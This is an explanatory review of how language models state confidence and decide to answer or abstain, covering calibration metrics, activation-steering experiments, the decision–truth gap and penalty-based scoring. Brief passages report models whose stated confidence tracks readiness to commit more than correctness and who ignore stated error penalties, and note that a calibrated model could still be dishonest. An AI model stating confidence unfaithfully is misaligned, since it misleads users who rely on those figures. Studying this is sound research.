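# How Language Models Use Stated Confidence and Put Uncertainty into Words

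## What a model's confidence is and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece (a token) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. Users rarely see those probabilities, but the text can express confidence, either as a number ("90% sure") or as a phrase ("I think", "almost certainly").

Suppose a user asks an assistant with web access whether a small museum in Ghent opens on Mondays. The assistant says it does and that it is about 90% sure. It then moves on to the train timetable without checking the museum's website, and the user buys a ticket for Monday.

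This example raises three questions that need different experiments. The first is whether the 90% contributed to the model skipping the search, since it might have gone straight to the timetable after writing "60%" as well. To find out, a researcher has to change the confidence and watch the model's next step. The second is whether the figure matches anything in the model's state, and whether answers it gives at 90% are right nine times in ten. Testing this requires a second measure of confidence and a list of correct answers. The third is how the figure affected the user, who might have phoned the museum after reading "I think so", or might have bought the ticket regardless. Testing this requires human participants.

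### Reading confidence from a model

Internal confidence is the information in a model's state about how likely its answer is to be right. It can't be observed directly. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) treat it as a hidden probability distribution over the possible answers, and every practical measure as an estimate of it. They do not assume that a model actually contains such a distribution. Three estimates are in common use.

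**Token-probability confidence** can be calculated from a single run of the model, using the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers. In the museum example, a researcher looks at the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" just before the model writes its answer, and finds, say, 0.63 and 0.27. The remaining 0.10 belongs to other tokens, so the researcher rescales the pair to 0.70 and 0.30, then usually adjusts the result again to fit the accuracy observed on other questions.

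The method is harder to apply when the answer is free text. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of the first US president. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, make the more general point that token probabilities describe uncertainty about how to phrase a claim, whereas a person who calls a vaccine likely to work is expressing confidence about the vaccine itself. Adding up the probabilities of all paraphrases would solve this, but nobody can list every paraphrase of a complicated claim. The usual workaround is to turn the question into a choice between single tokens, such as lettered options.

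**Sampling consistency** measures confidence by how often a model gives the same answer, instead of using its probabilities. The researcher asks the same question perhaps 16 times and groups the answers that mean the same thing, often with another language model as the judge. If 12 of the 16 answers are that the museum is open on Mondays, confidence in that answer is 75%. Differences in wording no longer affect the result, but every additional sample takes more compute.

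Measuring confidence this way relies on what Matta and colleagues call sampling faithfulness, the assumption that the spread of answers under random sampling mirrors how the model divides its confidence. This is a strong assumption, because the spread depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much the output varies from run to run. With the temperature near zero, all 16 answers will agree regardless of what the model knows. A thoroughly learned misconception will also appear in all 16 answers.

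**Stated confidence**, also called verbal or verbalized confidence, is the number or label that a model writes about its own answer. Measuring it requires only the model's text output, so it works with any chat model. Matta and colleagues note that it presupposes accurate introspection and calibrated verbalization, meaning that the model must have access to its internal confidence and put it on the right scale. The ability to write percentages guarantees neither, since people write "90% sure" in all sorts of texts and a model can simply reproduce the phrase.

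Which measure a researcher can use depends a good deal on access. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware sees every probability. Commercial interfaces expose less:

- Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the documentation of a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude, lists requests for log probabilities as ignored and the corresponding output field as always empty. The layer also returns exactly one answer per request, so 16 samples take 16 requests.
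- OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* allows log probabilities only when the user sets the model's reasoning effort to "none". With any other setting, or with the older GPT-5 models, the request produces an error. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the effort settings of that newer model run from "low" to "max". If the same rule still applies, it offers no token probabilities at all.
- For Google's models there is a developer's forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, which reports that those two return no log probabilities where the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

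For many commercial models, then, an outsider has stated confidence and repeated sampling to work with, and sampling is the expensive one.

### Where the practice of asking came from

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its own "proposed answer" and asked whether that answer was true or false. They used the probability of the token "True" as the measure of confidence, which they called P(True). In a variant, the model first sees five of its own sampled answers and then judges one of them. P(True) is a hybrid measure because the model judges its own answer, but the researcher reads that judgment from token probabilities rather than from a written statement.

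"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" defines P(IK) as the probability a model assigns to "I know" before proposing an answer. The researchers added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict the share of correct answers among 30 samples per question. A high share does not always mean knowledge. For example, a model that picks integers at random will be right about three times in four when asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100.

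Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to write its confidence as text after each answer to an arithmetic problem, such as "61%" or "Medium". They called this verbalized probability. Part of its appeal was that a user without technical training could ask, "How sure are you about what you just said?"

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used prompts instead of special training. They tested chat models that companies had tuned on human ratings, many of which did not provide token probabilities. Some prompts asked the model for an answer and a probability together, and others asked for the probability in a later turn. The model could also list up to four guesses with a probability for each, or choose a phrase from a scale that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". To score the phrases, Tian and colleagues converted them to numbers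 in two ways. One used a survey of 123 people to measure what readers take each phrase to mean. The other used the model's accuracy on other questions where it had chosen the same phrase.

This work has not produced a standard way to measure confidence. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself* (2026), which traces the research from P(True) onward, reports that the reliability of confidence scores depends strongly on the prompt and the extraction method. A reported confidence is therefore incomplete unless the paper gives both the model and the prompt that produced it.

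### Calibration, discrimination and faithful wording

A confidence score can be good or bad in several respects, and papers do not always keep them apart.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition: among all answers with confidence p, the share of correct ones should be p, for every p between 0 and 1. With a finite set of answers one can only approximate this. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which the researcher sorts n answers into bins B₁, B₂, … by confidence and computes

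ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those answers that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

Take a model that answers 100 questions and states only two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 |
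| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 |

ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, but the result depends on conventions that vary between papers. Matta and colleagues square each gap, average the squares, and take the root, which gives 0.15 for the same answers. Tian and colleagues describe a squared gap without mentioning a root, which would give 0.024. The bins also differ. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten with equal numbers of answers in each. ECEs from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

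Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 66 right answers and 34 wrong ones, which makes 2,244 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 672 pairs, the wrong one does in 432, and 1,140 are ties. AUROC is therefore (672 + 570) / 2,244, or about 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than random ranking and 1 is perfect.

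So the stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, and a user who accepts only the 90% answers is right 70% of the time instead of 66%. Better calibration would not help. If software replaced every "90%" with "70%", ECE would fall to zero, but AUROC would stay at 0.55 because the order of the answers would not change. Matta and colleagues give the extreme case of a constant predictor. A model that attached "66%" to all 100 answers would be perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence would not help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, a model that stated 20% for every right answer and 10% for every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1 and terrible calibration.

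The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The example scores 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.224 from always stating 66% confidence. Older papers may use "AUC" for a quantity other than AUROC. Tian and colleagues use it for the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, which rises with the model's overall accuracy.

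Calibration also has the weakness that it depends on both the score and the set of questions. Suppose half of the 60 answers at 90% concern history, with 27 of 30 right, and half concern chemistry, with 15 of 30 right. The total is still 42. The model's 90% is exactly right on history but 40 points too high on chemistry, and the ECE of the whole set does not show this difference.

A model's wording is faithful when it sounds as sure as the model is. If the model's sampled answers split six to four on whether a museum is open on Mondays, "I think it's open, but I'm not sure" is faithful and "It is definitely open on Mondays" is unfaithful, regardless of which answer is true. Scoring faithfulness requires a formula that compares the strength of the wording with another measure of the model's confidence, so any flaw in that measure also affects the score.

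Good calibration does not guarantee faithfulness either. Lin and colleagues point out that a model could be well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs, and they think such a model could still be dishonest in a sense.

### Words that signal confidence

Ordinary text usually expresses confidence without numbers. An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that signals how sure the speaker is or where the information comes from. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) classifies these markers using earlier work in linguistics.

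Hedges weaken a claim. Some make its content less precise ("about", "somewhat"), and others lower the speaker's commitment to it ("I think", "perhaps"). Boosters, such as "undoubtedly" or "I'm certain", strengthen a claim. Factive verbs like "know" and "realize" usually strengthen it too, because they presuppose that what follows is true. "He believes Madrid is the capital of France" can be true of someone who is mistaken, but "He realizes Madrid is the capital of France" can't, because "realizes" presupposes that Madrid is the capital. A factive expression can still be weak, and Zhou and colleagues count "I vaguely remember it's…" as both.

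Evidentials are phrases, such as "Wikipedia says", "I heard" and "they said", that attribute a claim to a source. They can raise or lower confidence depending on the source, and some don't identify a usable one.

People don't always use a marker such as "might" to report their confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and models express doubt, gives the example "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", where the speaker may be quite sure and just being polite. This ambiguity makes wording harder to score than a percentage.

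### Two techniques

Temperature scaling corrects token probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. The researcher divides the model's raw scores for the options by a single number T before turning them into probabilities, and picks the T that best fits a set of questions with known answers. For example, a T of 2 turns 90% against 10% into 75% against 25%. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that the order of the options stays the same, so the most probable answer and the model's accuracy do not change.

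Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. A researcher can look for a direction in the activations that separates, for example, confident answers from unconfident ones, then add some amount of that direction while the model runs. If the model then declines more questions, the direction helps cause it to decline. A researcher could not conclude this from a correlation alone.

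## Whether internal confidence decides when a model answers or abstains

A model that is unsure of an answer can decline to give it, and researchers can count how often it does. Neuroscientists have long studied a similar choice in animals. After a rat smells a mixture of odours and picks a side, it can wait for a delayed reward or leave and start another trial, and neuroscientists use its willingness to wait to measure its confidence. With a language model, researchers can measure confidence separately beforehand and test whether it predicts the choice to answer or abstain.

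Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this with four models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They left out a fifth, Llama 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. Phases 1 and 2 tested whether confidence predicts abstention. In Phase 3 they altered a model's activations, and in Phase 4 they altered its instructions.

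### Predicting abstention from confidence

The models' confidence is measured before they can abstain, because an "abstain" option takes probability away from the other options. With that option, a low score may reflect a decision to abstain instead of the reason for that decision. In Phase 1, each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. One question was about who received a certain engineering award in 2010, and its options were three names and "Golden Gate".

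Kumaran and colleagues measured both token-probability confidence and stated confidence for every answer. For the first, they took the probability of the chosen option and corrected it by temperature scaling fitted on another 1,000 questions. For the second, they showed the model its own answer in a separate run and asked for one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Phase 2 used the same questions but added a fifth option, for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It was right on 69.1% of those it answered, compared with 63.7% of all the questions in Phase 1.

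To see what drove these abstentions, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic model:

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C·C + β_D·D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the token-probability confidence from Phase 1, between 0 and 1. D is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right, so a high D means an easy question. The implicit threshold, −(β₀ + β_D·D) / β_C, is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time. The policy temperature, 1 / |β_C|, describes how gradually the abstention rate changes with confidence around that threshold, and is unrelated to the sampling temperature.

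For GPT-4o, the simplest version of the statistical model, without D, has an intercept β₀ of 2.746 and a confidence coefficient β_C of −4.871. It predicts an abstention rate of 69% at a confidence of 0.4 and 24% at 0.8. The policy temperature is about 0.2, so predicted abstention falls from 50% at the threshold to 27% when confidence is 20 percentage points higher. A language model with a very small policy temperature would switch abruptly from abstaining to answering as its confidence crossed the threshold.

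Kumaran and colleagues put GPT-4o's implicit threshold at about 77%. This figure fits the coefficients of their largest regression model, which has several more predictors, but the two coefficients above give 56%. The slope is similar in both models (−4.87 and −5.26), so the effect of confidence is better established than where the threshold lies.

Kumaran and colleagues included the other predictors to test whether the model abstains for simpler reasons, such as a question being hard, about an obscure topic, or worded in a certain way. They measured obscurity by how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and wording by ten components of a numerical representation of the question. In the combined model, the standardized effect of confidence was about ten times that of any other predictor.

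Confidence still leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. On its own it reached a pseudo-R² of 0.106, on a scale where 0 means no improvement over always predicting the average rate. Nor did abstaining pay off in accuracy terms. Between the two phases GPT-4o's wrong answers fell by 229, but its right answers fell by 337. One reason is that its confidence separated right from wrong answers only moderately, with an AUROC of 0.75 on these questions. (The paper's main text gives 0.90, in its account of the calibration questions.)

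### Steering confidence

Phase 2 showed only a correlation, so in Phase 3 Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could read and change.

They built the steering direction from Phase 2 questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, they computed a margin, the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They took 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one, averaged each group's activations at the last prompt token, and subtracted one average from the other. They then added this direction, or its reverse, while running the model on 500 other questions.

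Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering to 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering, as one would expect if the model was attempting questions it would otherwise have skipped.

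Steering may have affected abstention by changing the model's confidence or by changing how much confidence it required before answering. Kumaran and colleagues separated these with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They measured confidence as the rise in the best answer's probability minus the rise in the probability of abstaining. Each unit of steering increased this measure by 0.11, and each unit increase in the measure lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. Through confidence, steering therefore lowered the log-odds by about 0.55 per unit, which is 67% of the total reduction of 0.82. A change in the rule that links confidence to abstention accounted for another 26%.

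The 67% is less informative than it looks. Gemma always gave the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when "abstain" was more probable than every answer. The mediation analysis measures confidence by the change in the difference between these probabilities, so it shows little more than that the model abstains when abstaining becomes the most probable option.

The steering direction has a similar weakness. The margin used to select the questions included the probability of abstaining, so the direction may partly represent "abstain" and only partly "unsure". Kumaran and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a steering vector should come from the setting where it will be used. Their result does show that this direction controls abstention, but a cleaner test of confidence would take the direction from a setting where the model could not abstain. Kumaran later did this in another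 model.

### Giving the model a threshold

In Phase 4 the prompt gave the model a confidence threshold of T%, with T ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The model had to silently estimate the probability that its answer was correct, then answer if the estimate was above T% and otherwise choose option 5 to consult an "oracle" model. This task is simpler than one where errors carry a penalty and the model has to work out the threshold itself.

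All four models abstained more as T rose, and at any given T they abstained more on questions where their Phase 1 confidence had been low. Kumaran and colleagues added T to the logistic model and calculated the instructed threshold at which each model abstains half the time. For GPT-4o, leaving out a small term for difficulty, it is

T₅₀ = −97.6 + 1.80 × confidence

with both quantities in percent. A calibrated model that followed the instruction exactly would have T₅₀ equal to its confidence. At 80% confidence GPT-4o's T₅₀ is only 46, so it abstained half the time when the prompt asked for just 46% confidence. The multiplier of 1.80, which the paper calls the scale, means that one point of confidence offset 1.8 points of threshold.

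| Model | Abstention in Phase 2 | Implicit threshold | Scale in Phase 4 | Pseudo-R², T alone | Pseudo-R², T and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 1.80 | 0.105 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 0.66 | 0.342 | 0.368 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 1.05 | 0.092 | 0.128 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 1.49 | 0.111 | 0.207 |

Confidence improved the prediction of whether each model would answer or abstain, but the size of the improvement varied widely. It more than doubled the fit for GPT-4o, while for Gemma the instructed threshold accounted for nearly all of the fit.

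Gemma's figures also depend on a selected prompt. With the other models' prompt, it abstained less than 5% of the time until T reached 80, and the threshold had no significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases. Thirteen produced more than 80% abstention at T = 100, and the researchers kept the one that produced 100%. Selecting a prompt this way favours a strong effect of the threshold, though it doesn't directly favour an effect of confidence. The difference between prompts also shows that Gemma can follow such an instruction under some wordings and barely respond to it under others.

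Kumaran and colleagues describe a two-stage process in which the model forms its confidence and then compares it with a threshold. They argue that the instruction giving the threshold acts mainly on the comparison, because Phase 1 confidence still predicts abstention at every threshold T. But they measured that confidence before the model saw any threshold, so the instruction could not have altered it. When they measured the probabilities again during Phase 4, these already reflected the instruction. The two-stage description fits the behaviour well, but the experiment can't show whether the model's internal confidence stays the same when the threshold changes.

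The models are also a narrow sample. All four are older models that answered with a single digit, without reasoning first. A model that works through a problem can notice a mistake halfway and go back, and it might use confidence at many points along the way. None of the four phases tested this.

### What stated confidence adds

The ten-label confidence ratings from Phase 1 predicted correctness much less well than the token-probability confidence discussed so far. Across the four models, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, close to chance, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token-probability confidence. The two measures correlated only moderately, at 0.32 to 0.43.

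Yet the ratings predicted abstention about as well as token-probability confidence did. In Phase 2, stated confidence was the better predictor for Gemma and, narrowly, for Qwen, while token-probability confidence was better for GPT-4o and DeepSeek. Each measure improved a regression that already included the other. Adding stated confidence raised the pseudo-R² by 0.035 to 0.064, and an improvement remained after the researchers recalibrated the ratings. The same held in Phase 4, although the gain for DeepSeek was only 0.002.

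Kumaran and colleagues looked for a common source of stated confidence and token-probability confidence in Gemma's activations just before it answered in Phase 1. They trained linear probes, simple models that predict a quantity from a weighted sum of activations. The probes explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% in token-probability confidence. Adding either measure to the activations did little to improve predictions of the other. They conclude that both measures partly reflect a richer internal state.

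That state also contained information about abstention that neither measure captured. After the researchers accounted for both measures, the activations still predicted Phase 2 abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, even though the model had not yet seen an option to abstain. Differences in question difficulty or wording did not explain this result, and the paper does not identify what does.

### The decision–truth gap

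The confidence measure predicts abstention well but barely separates right answers from wrong ones, which is strange for a measure of confidence. A follow-up from June, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), examined it more closely.

Unlike in the four-phase experiment, the model now decides about an answer it has already given. It first answers a question. In a separate call, it sees the question and its answer and reports its confidence, as one of ten labels or as a number from 0 to 100. In another call, it sees the question and its answer, but not its confidence report, and chooses either to send the answer to a fictitious user or to abstain.

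Kumaran compared how well each measure predicted the two outcomes on the same questions. He calls the difference the decision–truth gap:

Δ = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness)

Take GPT-4o's numerical confidence on the SimpleQA factual questions. It predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.84 and correctness with 0.60, so the gap is 0.24. He ran this comparison with four models that did not reason first, on SimpleQA and on the harder MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. That makes eight combinations of model and question set:

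| Measure | Range of the gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten labels | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0–100 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Token-probability confidence | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

The median for the 0–100 scale leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where more than 98% of the reports were exactly 100.

Stated confidence can show a large gap without being the best predictor of abstention. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, token-probability confidence also reached 0.84 in predicting abstention, but its gap was smaller because it predicted correctness better, at 0.74. In most of the other combinations, too, the stated measures were much weaker at predicting correctness, while neither kind of measure was consistently better at predicting abstention. Filtering out errors by stated confidence will therefore often remove answers the model would have withheld anyway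 and let through wrong answers it would have given.

The cautious wording of the abstention prompt did not produce the gap. Kumaran repeated the decision with a neutral prompt, and GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA dropped from 72% to 35%. The median gap was +0.16 for the ten labels and +0.01 for token probabilities. A similarity between the prompts may still contribute to the gap. The confidence and decision prompts both show the model its earlier answer and ask it to judge that answer, whereas the token probabilities come from when the model first chose it.

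### Two explanations of the gap

Kumaran points out that a gap can arise even if stated confidence is purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose the model abstains whenever its estimate falls below 60%. The estimate then predicts abstention perfectly, but it predicts correctness only as well as the model can judge it. He therefore sets out two accounts:

- Stated confidence is a noisy reading of a signal about correctness, and the model abstains when the reading is below a threshold.
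- Stated confidence is the sum of that signal and a separate readiness to commit, which is unrelated to correctness. Again the model abstains when the total is below a threshold.

To tell the noise and readiness accounts apart, he removed the signal about correctness from stated confidence. He could not observe that signal directly, so he used token-probability confidence, the best available predictor of correctness in these models. For each combination, he fitted a straight line predicting stated confidence from token-probability confidence and took the residual, which is the part of stated confidence that the line does not predict. He reasoned that the residual should predict neither abstention nor correctness if the noise account is right, and only abstention if the readiness account is right.

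For the ten labels, the residual predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, near chance. The effect varied a lot. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's residual kept about 90% of the original predictive power for abstention, while GPT-4o's kept 17%. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing stated confidence from token-probability confidence. That residual still predicted both outcomes, at 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention. He concludes that stated confidence is better understood as a measure of the model's readiness to commit than as an estimate of correctness.

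The problem with this test is that the residual would also predict abstention in the noise account as he defines it. In that account, the model applies its threshold to the noisy reading, so noise that lowers the reading also makes the model more likely to abstain. The residual would not predict abstention only if the noise affected the report but not the decision.

The result therefore rules out a narrower idea, that reported confidence and the decision to answer or abstain share only evidence about correctness. They also share something unrelated to whether the answer is right. Kumaran calls this readiness to commit, but it could equally be a faulty estimate of correctness that affects both, as when a person who overestimates their knowledge of chemistry sounds sure and answers too readily. The residual analysis does not distinguish these two explanations.

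### Reasoning models

The gap also appears in models that reason before answering. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B, Kimi K2 and GPT-oss-120B on four question sets, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions with free-text answers. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, at −0.08.

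Stated confidence sometimes predicted correctness fairly well in these models. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-oss-120B's stated confidence predicted abstention better (AUROC 0.96) than correctness (AUROC 0.77). On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen was right on 9% of the questions and abstained on 25%, so it would have given users many wrong answers.

These results are harder to interpret than the earlier ones because token-probability confidence was available in only seven combinations and is a poor measure here. A reasoning model often determines its answer well before writing it. Kumaran read the probabilities near the end of the reasoning or just after it, and stated confidence predicted correctness better than they did in four of the seven cases. A residual analysis therefore has no good substitute for the correctness signal. When he removed the effects of both actual correctness and token-probability confidence,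 stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention (range 36% to 98%).

The context also included the model's own reasoning, both when it reported confidence and when it decided whether to answer. A sentence in that reasoning such as "I can't verify this date" could have both lowered the confidence rating and prompted the model to abstain. The agreement between the rating and the decision may therefore come partly from this shared text, and not only from a state inside the model.

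### The state behind the report and the decision

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, looked for where Gemma 3 27B forms its stated confidence. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating. The model's internal state at any token depends only on the text up to that point, so its state at the line break could not reflect the request.

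Steering Gemma at the line break raised or lowered its later confidence rating, while steering it one token later did not. When the researchers copied the model's internal state at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Gemma had evidently formed at least part of its confidence before being asked for it.

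Kumaran then examined the corresponding position, just after the answer, in Gemma 4 31B. He trained one linear probe to predict whether the answer was correct and another to predict whether the model would later abstain. The correctness probe reached an AUROC of about 0.66. The abstention probe reached 0.94, even though the model had not yet seen the prompt that offered abstention. An abstention probe at the end of the question, before the options and the answer, reached only 0.68, so most of this information appeared later. The two probes' directions were almost exactly perpendicular, so moving along one barely changes the position along the other.

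For the causal test, he built one steering direction from answers with high and low stated confidence, and another from answers with high and low token-probability confidence. The two directions overlapped, so he removed from each the part it shared with the other. He then added what was left of each to the model's activations at the point where the model either answers or abstains, using 200 questions he had not used to build the directions.

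Steering Gemma 4 toward low stated confidence increased abstention. Steering it toward high stated confidence reduced abstention by a smaller amount, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of the questions to begin with. The direction specific to token probabilities also changed abstention. Both directions came from a phase without an option to abstain, so this experiment avoids the main weakness of the earlier steering study. However, it covers only one model, with its reasoning switched off. Kumaran did not attempt the test in Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate.

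### Sharing a state is different from using the report

These experiments do not test whether models act on the confidence they state. In both abstention studies, the researchers collected the stated confidence in a separate call and did not show it to the model when it decided. Reading its own "Unlikely" could not have caused GPT-4o to abstain, because that word was not in its context. In Phase 4, the researchers also told the models not to write down their estimates.

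The experiments support the view that some internal state affects both the confidence a model reports and its decision to answer or abstain, whichever a researcher asks for. Steering changes that state directly, so it can have an effect without a written report. Kumaran explicitly does not claim that the report itself causes the later abstention.

If a model's stated confidence only reflects its internal confidence, editing "90%" to "60%" in its output would not change what the model does next, and training it to state lower numbers would not necessarily make it abstain more often. If the model also uses the stated number, both changes could alter its behaviour.

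In the museum example, the same internal state could plausibly have led the model both to say "90%" and to skip the search, without the stated number influencing the decision to skip it.

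## How models choose when errors or help carry a cost

Whether 90% confidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the museum in Ghent is closed, a user who lives next door loses five minutes, while a user who comes by train loses a day and the price of a ticket. An assistant that acts sensibly on its confidence should check the website more readily for the traveller, even though its confidence in the opening hours is the same for both users.

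Researchers test this by telling the model in the prompt how many points it loses for an error or for using help. They keep the questions the same, vary the penalties, and compare the model's choices with the ones that would earn the most points.

### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model is right with probability c, the expected score from answering is

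c × 1 − (1 − c) × λ = c(1 + λ) − λ

This is zero or more when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

If the penalty λ is 10, the confidence threshold for answering is 10/11, or 0.909. At a confidence of 0.8, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points on average, so the model should abstain even though it is probably right. If it answers anyway, its regret (the expected points it loses by making the worse choice) is 1.2. Raw regret grows with the penalty, so *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides it by 1 + λ. The normalized regret here is 1.2 / 11 = 0.109, which is also the distance between the confidence and the threshold.

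Normalized regret assumes that the model's stated confidence is accurate. A model that states 95% confidence in every answer and never abstains has zero regret at λ = 10, no matter how many points it loses.

A prompt can also present the same choice as a reward for abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that a penalty of λ for errors is equivalent to a reward of λ / (1 + λ) for abstaining, with errors earning nothing. A penalty of 3, for example, becomes 75% credit for abstaining. The reward equals the confidence threshold for answering, so the model doesn't have to calculate the threshold.

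### Stating a penalty for errors

Wang and colleagues built a test called RiskEval and ran it on ten models. These included smaller commercial models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, open models such as Llama 4 Maverick, and two open models that reason before answering. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). In the prompt, the researchers stated the scoring rule, with penalties of up to 100, allowed the reply "ABSTAIN", and asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence.

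The models' average stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, which is appropriate because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But their abstention rates hardly changed either, and they kept answering almost everything at penalties where they should mostly have abstained. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, each model's decisions matched the threshold rule on only 12% to 62% of the questions.

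The models may not have used their confidence to decide whether to answer because the prompt hadn't told them to. Wang and colleagues therefore added the instruction "Use your confidence to decide whether to answer or ABSTAIN", along with advice to abstain when not confident enough. This barely changed how often the models abstained.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found much the same in 11 models with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the others.

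Kalai and colleagues got a more favourable result using the abstention-reward wording. They gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with thresholds of 0, 50, 75 and 90%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and stating the rule in the prompt improved their scores. At the 50% threshold, equivalent to a penalty of 1, GPT-5 averaged 0.18 points per question with the rule and 0.05 without it, and Grok 4 averaged 0.22 with it and 0.02 without it.

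The adjustment was still too small. At the 75% and 90% thresholds, all four models scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question.

### Paying for expert help

An unsure assistant often has a better option than abstaining. It can run a search, call a larger model or ask a person, but these take time or money and can also give wrong answers. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice with an imaginary expert whose accuracy and price are given in the prompt.

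A correct answer earns 1 point whether it comes from the model or the expert, and a wrong one earns 0. Asking costs a fixed fee f and a waiting cost w, even if the expert turns out to be wrong. If the expert's accuracy is a and the model's confidence is c, the model should ask when

c < a − f − w

For example, a model that is 70% sure should ask an expert with 95% accuracy if the total cost is 0.2, because asking is then worth 0.75. At a total cost of 0.3, asking is worth only 0.65, so the model should answer by itself.

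You et al. tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions, each under 54 conditions that combined three expert accuracies (60, 80 and 95%), three fees (0 to 0.2) and six waiting costs (0 to 1.5). They measured the models' confidence from token probabilities, using a separate prompt that didn't mention an expert, and calibrated it with temperature scaling.

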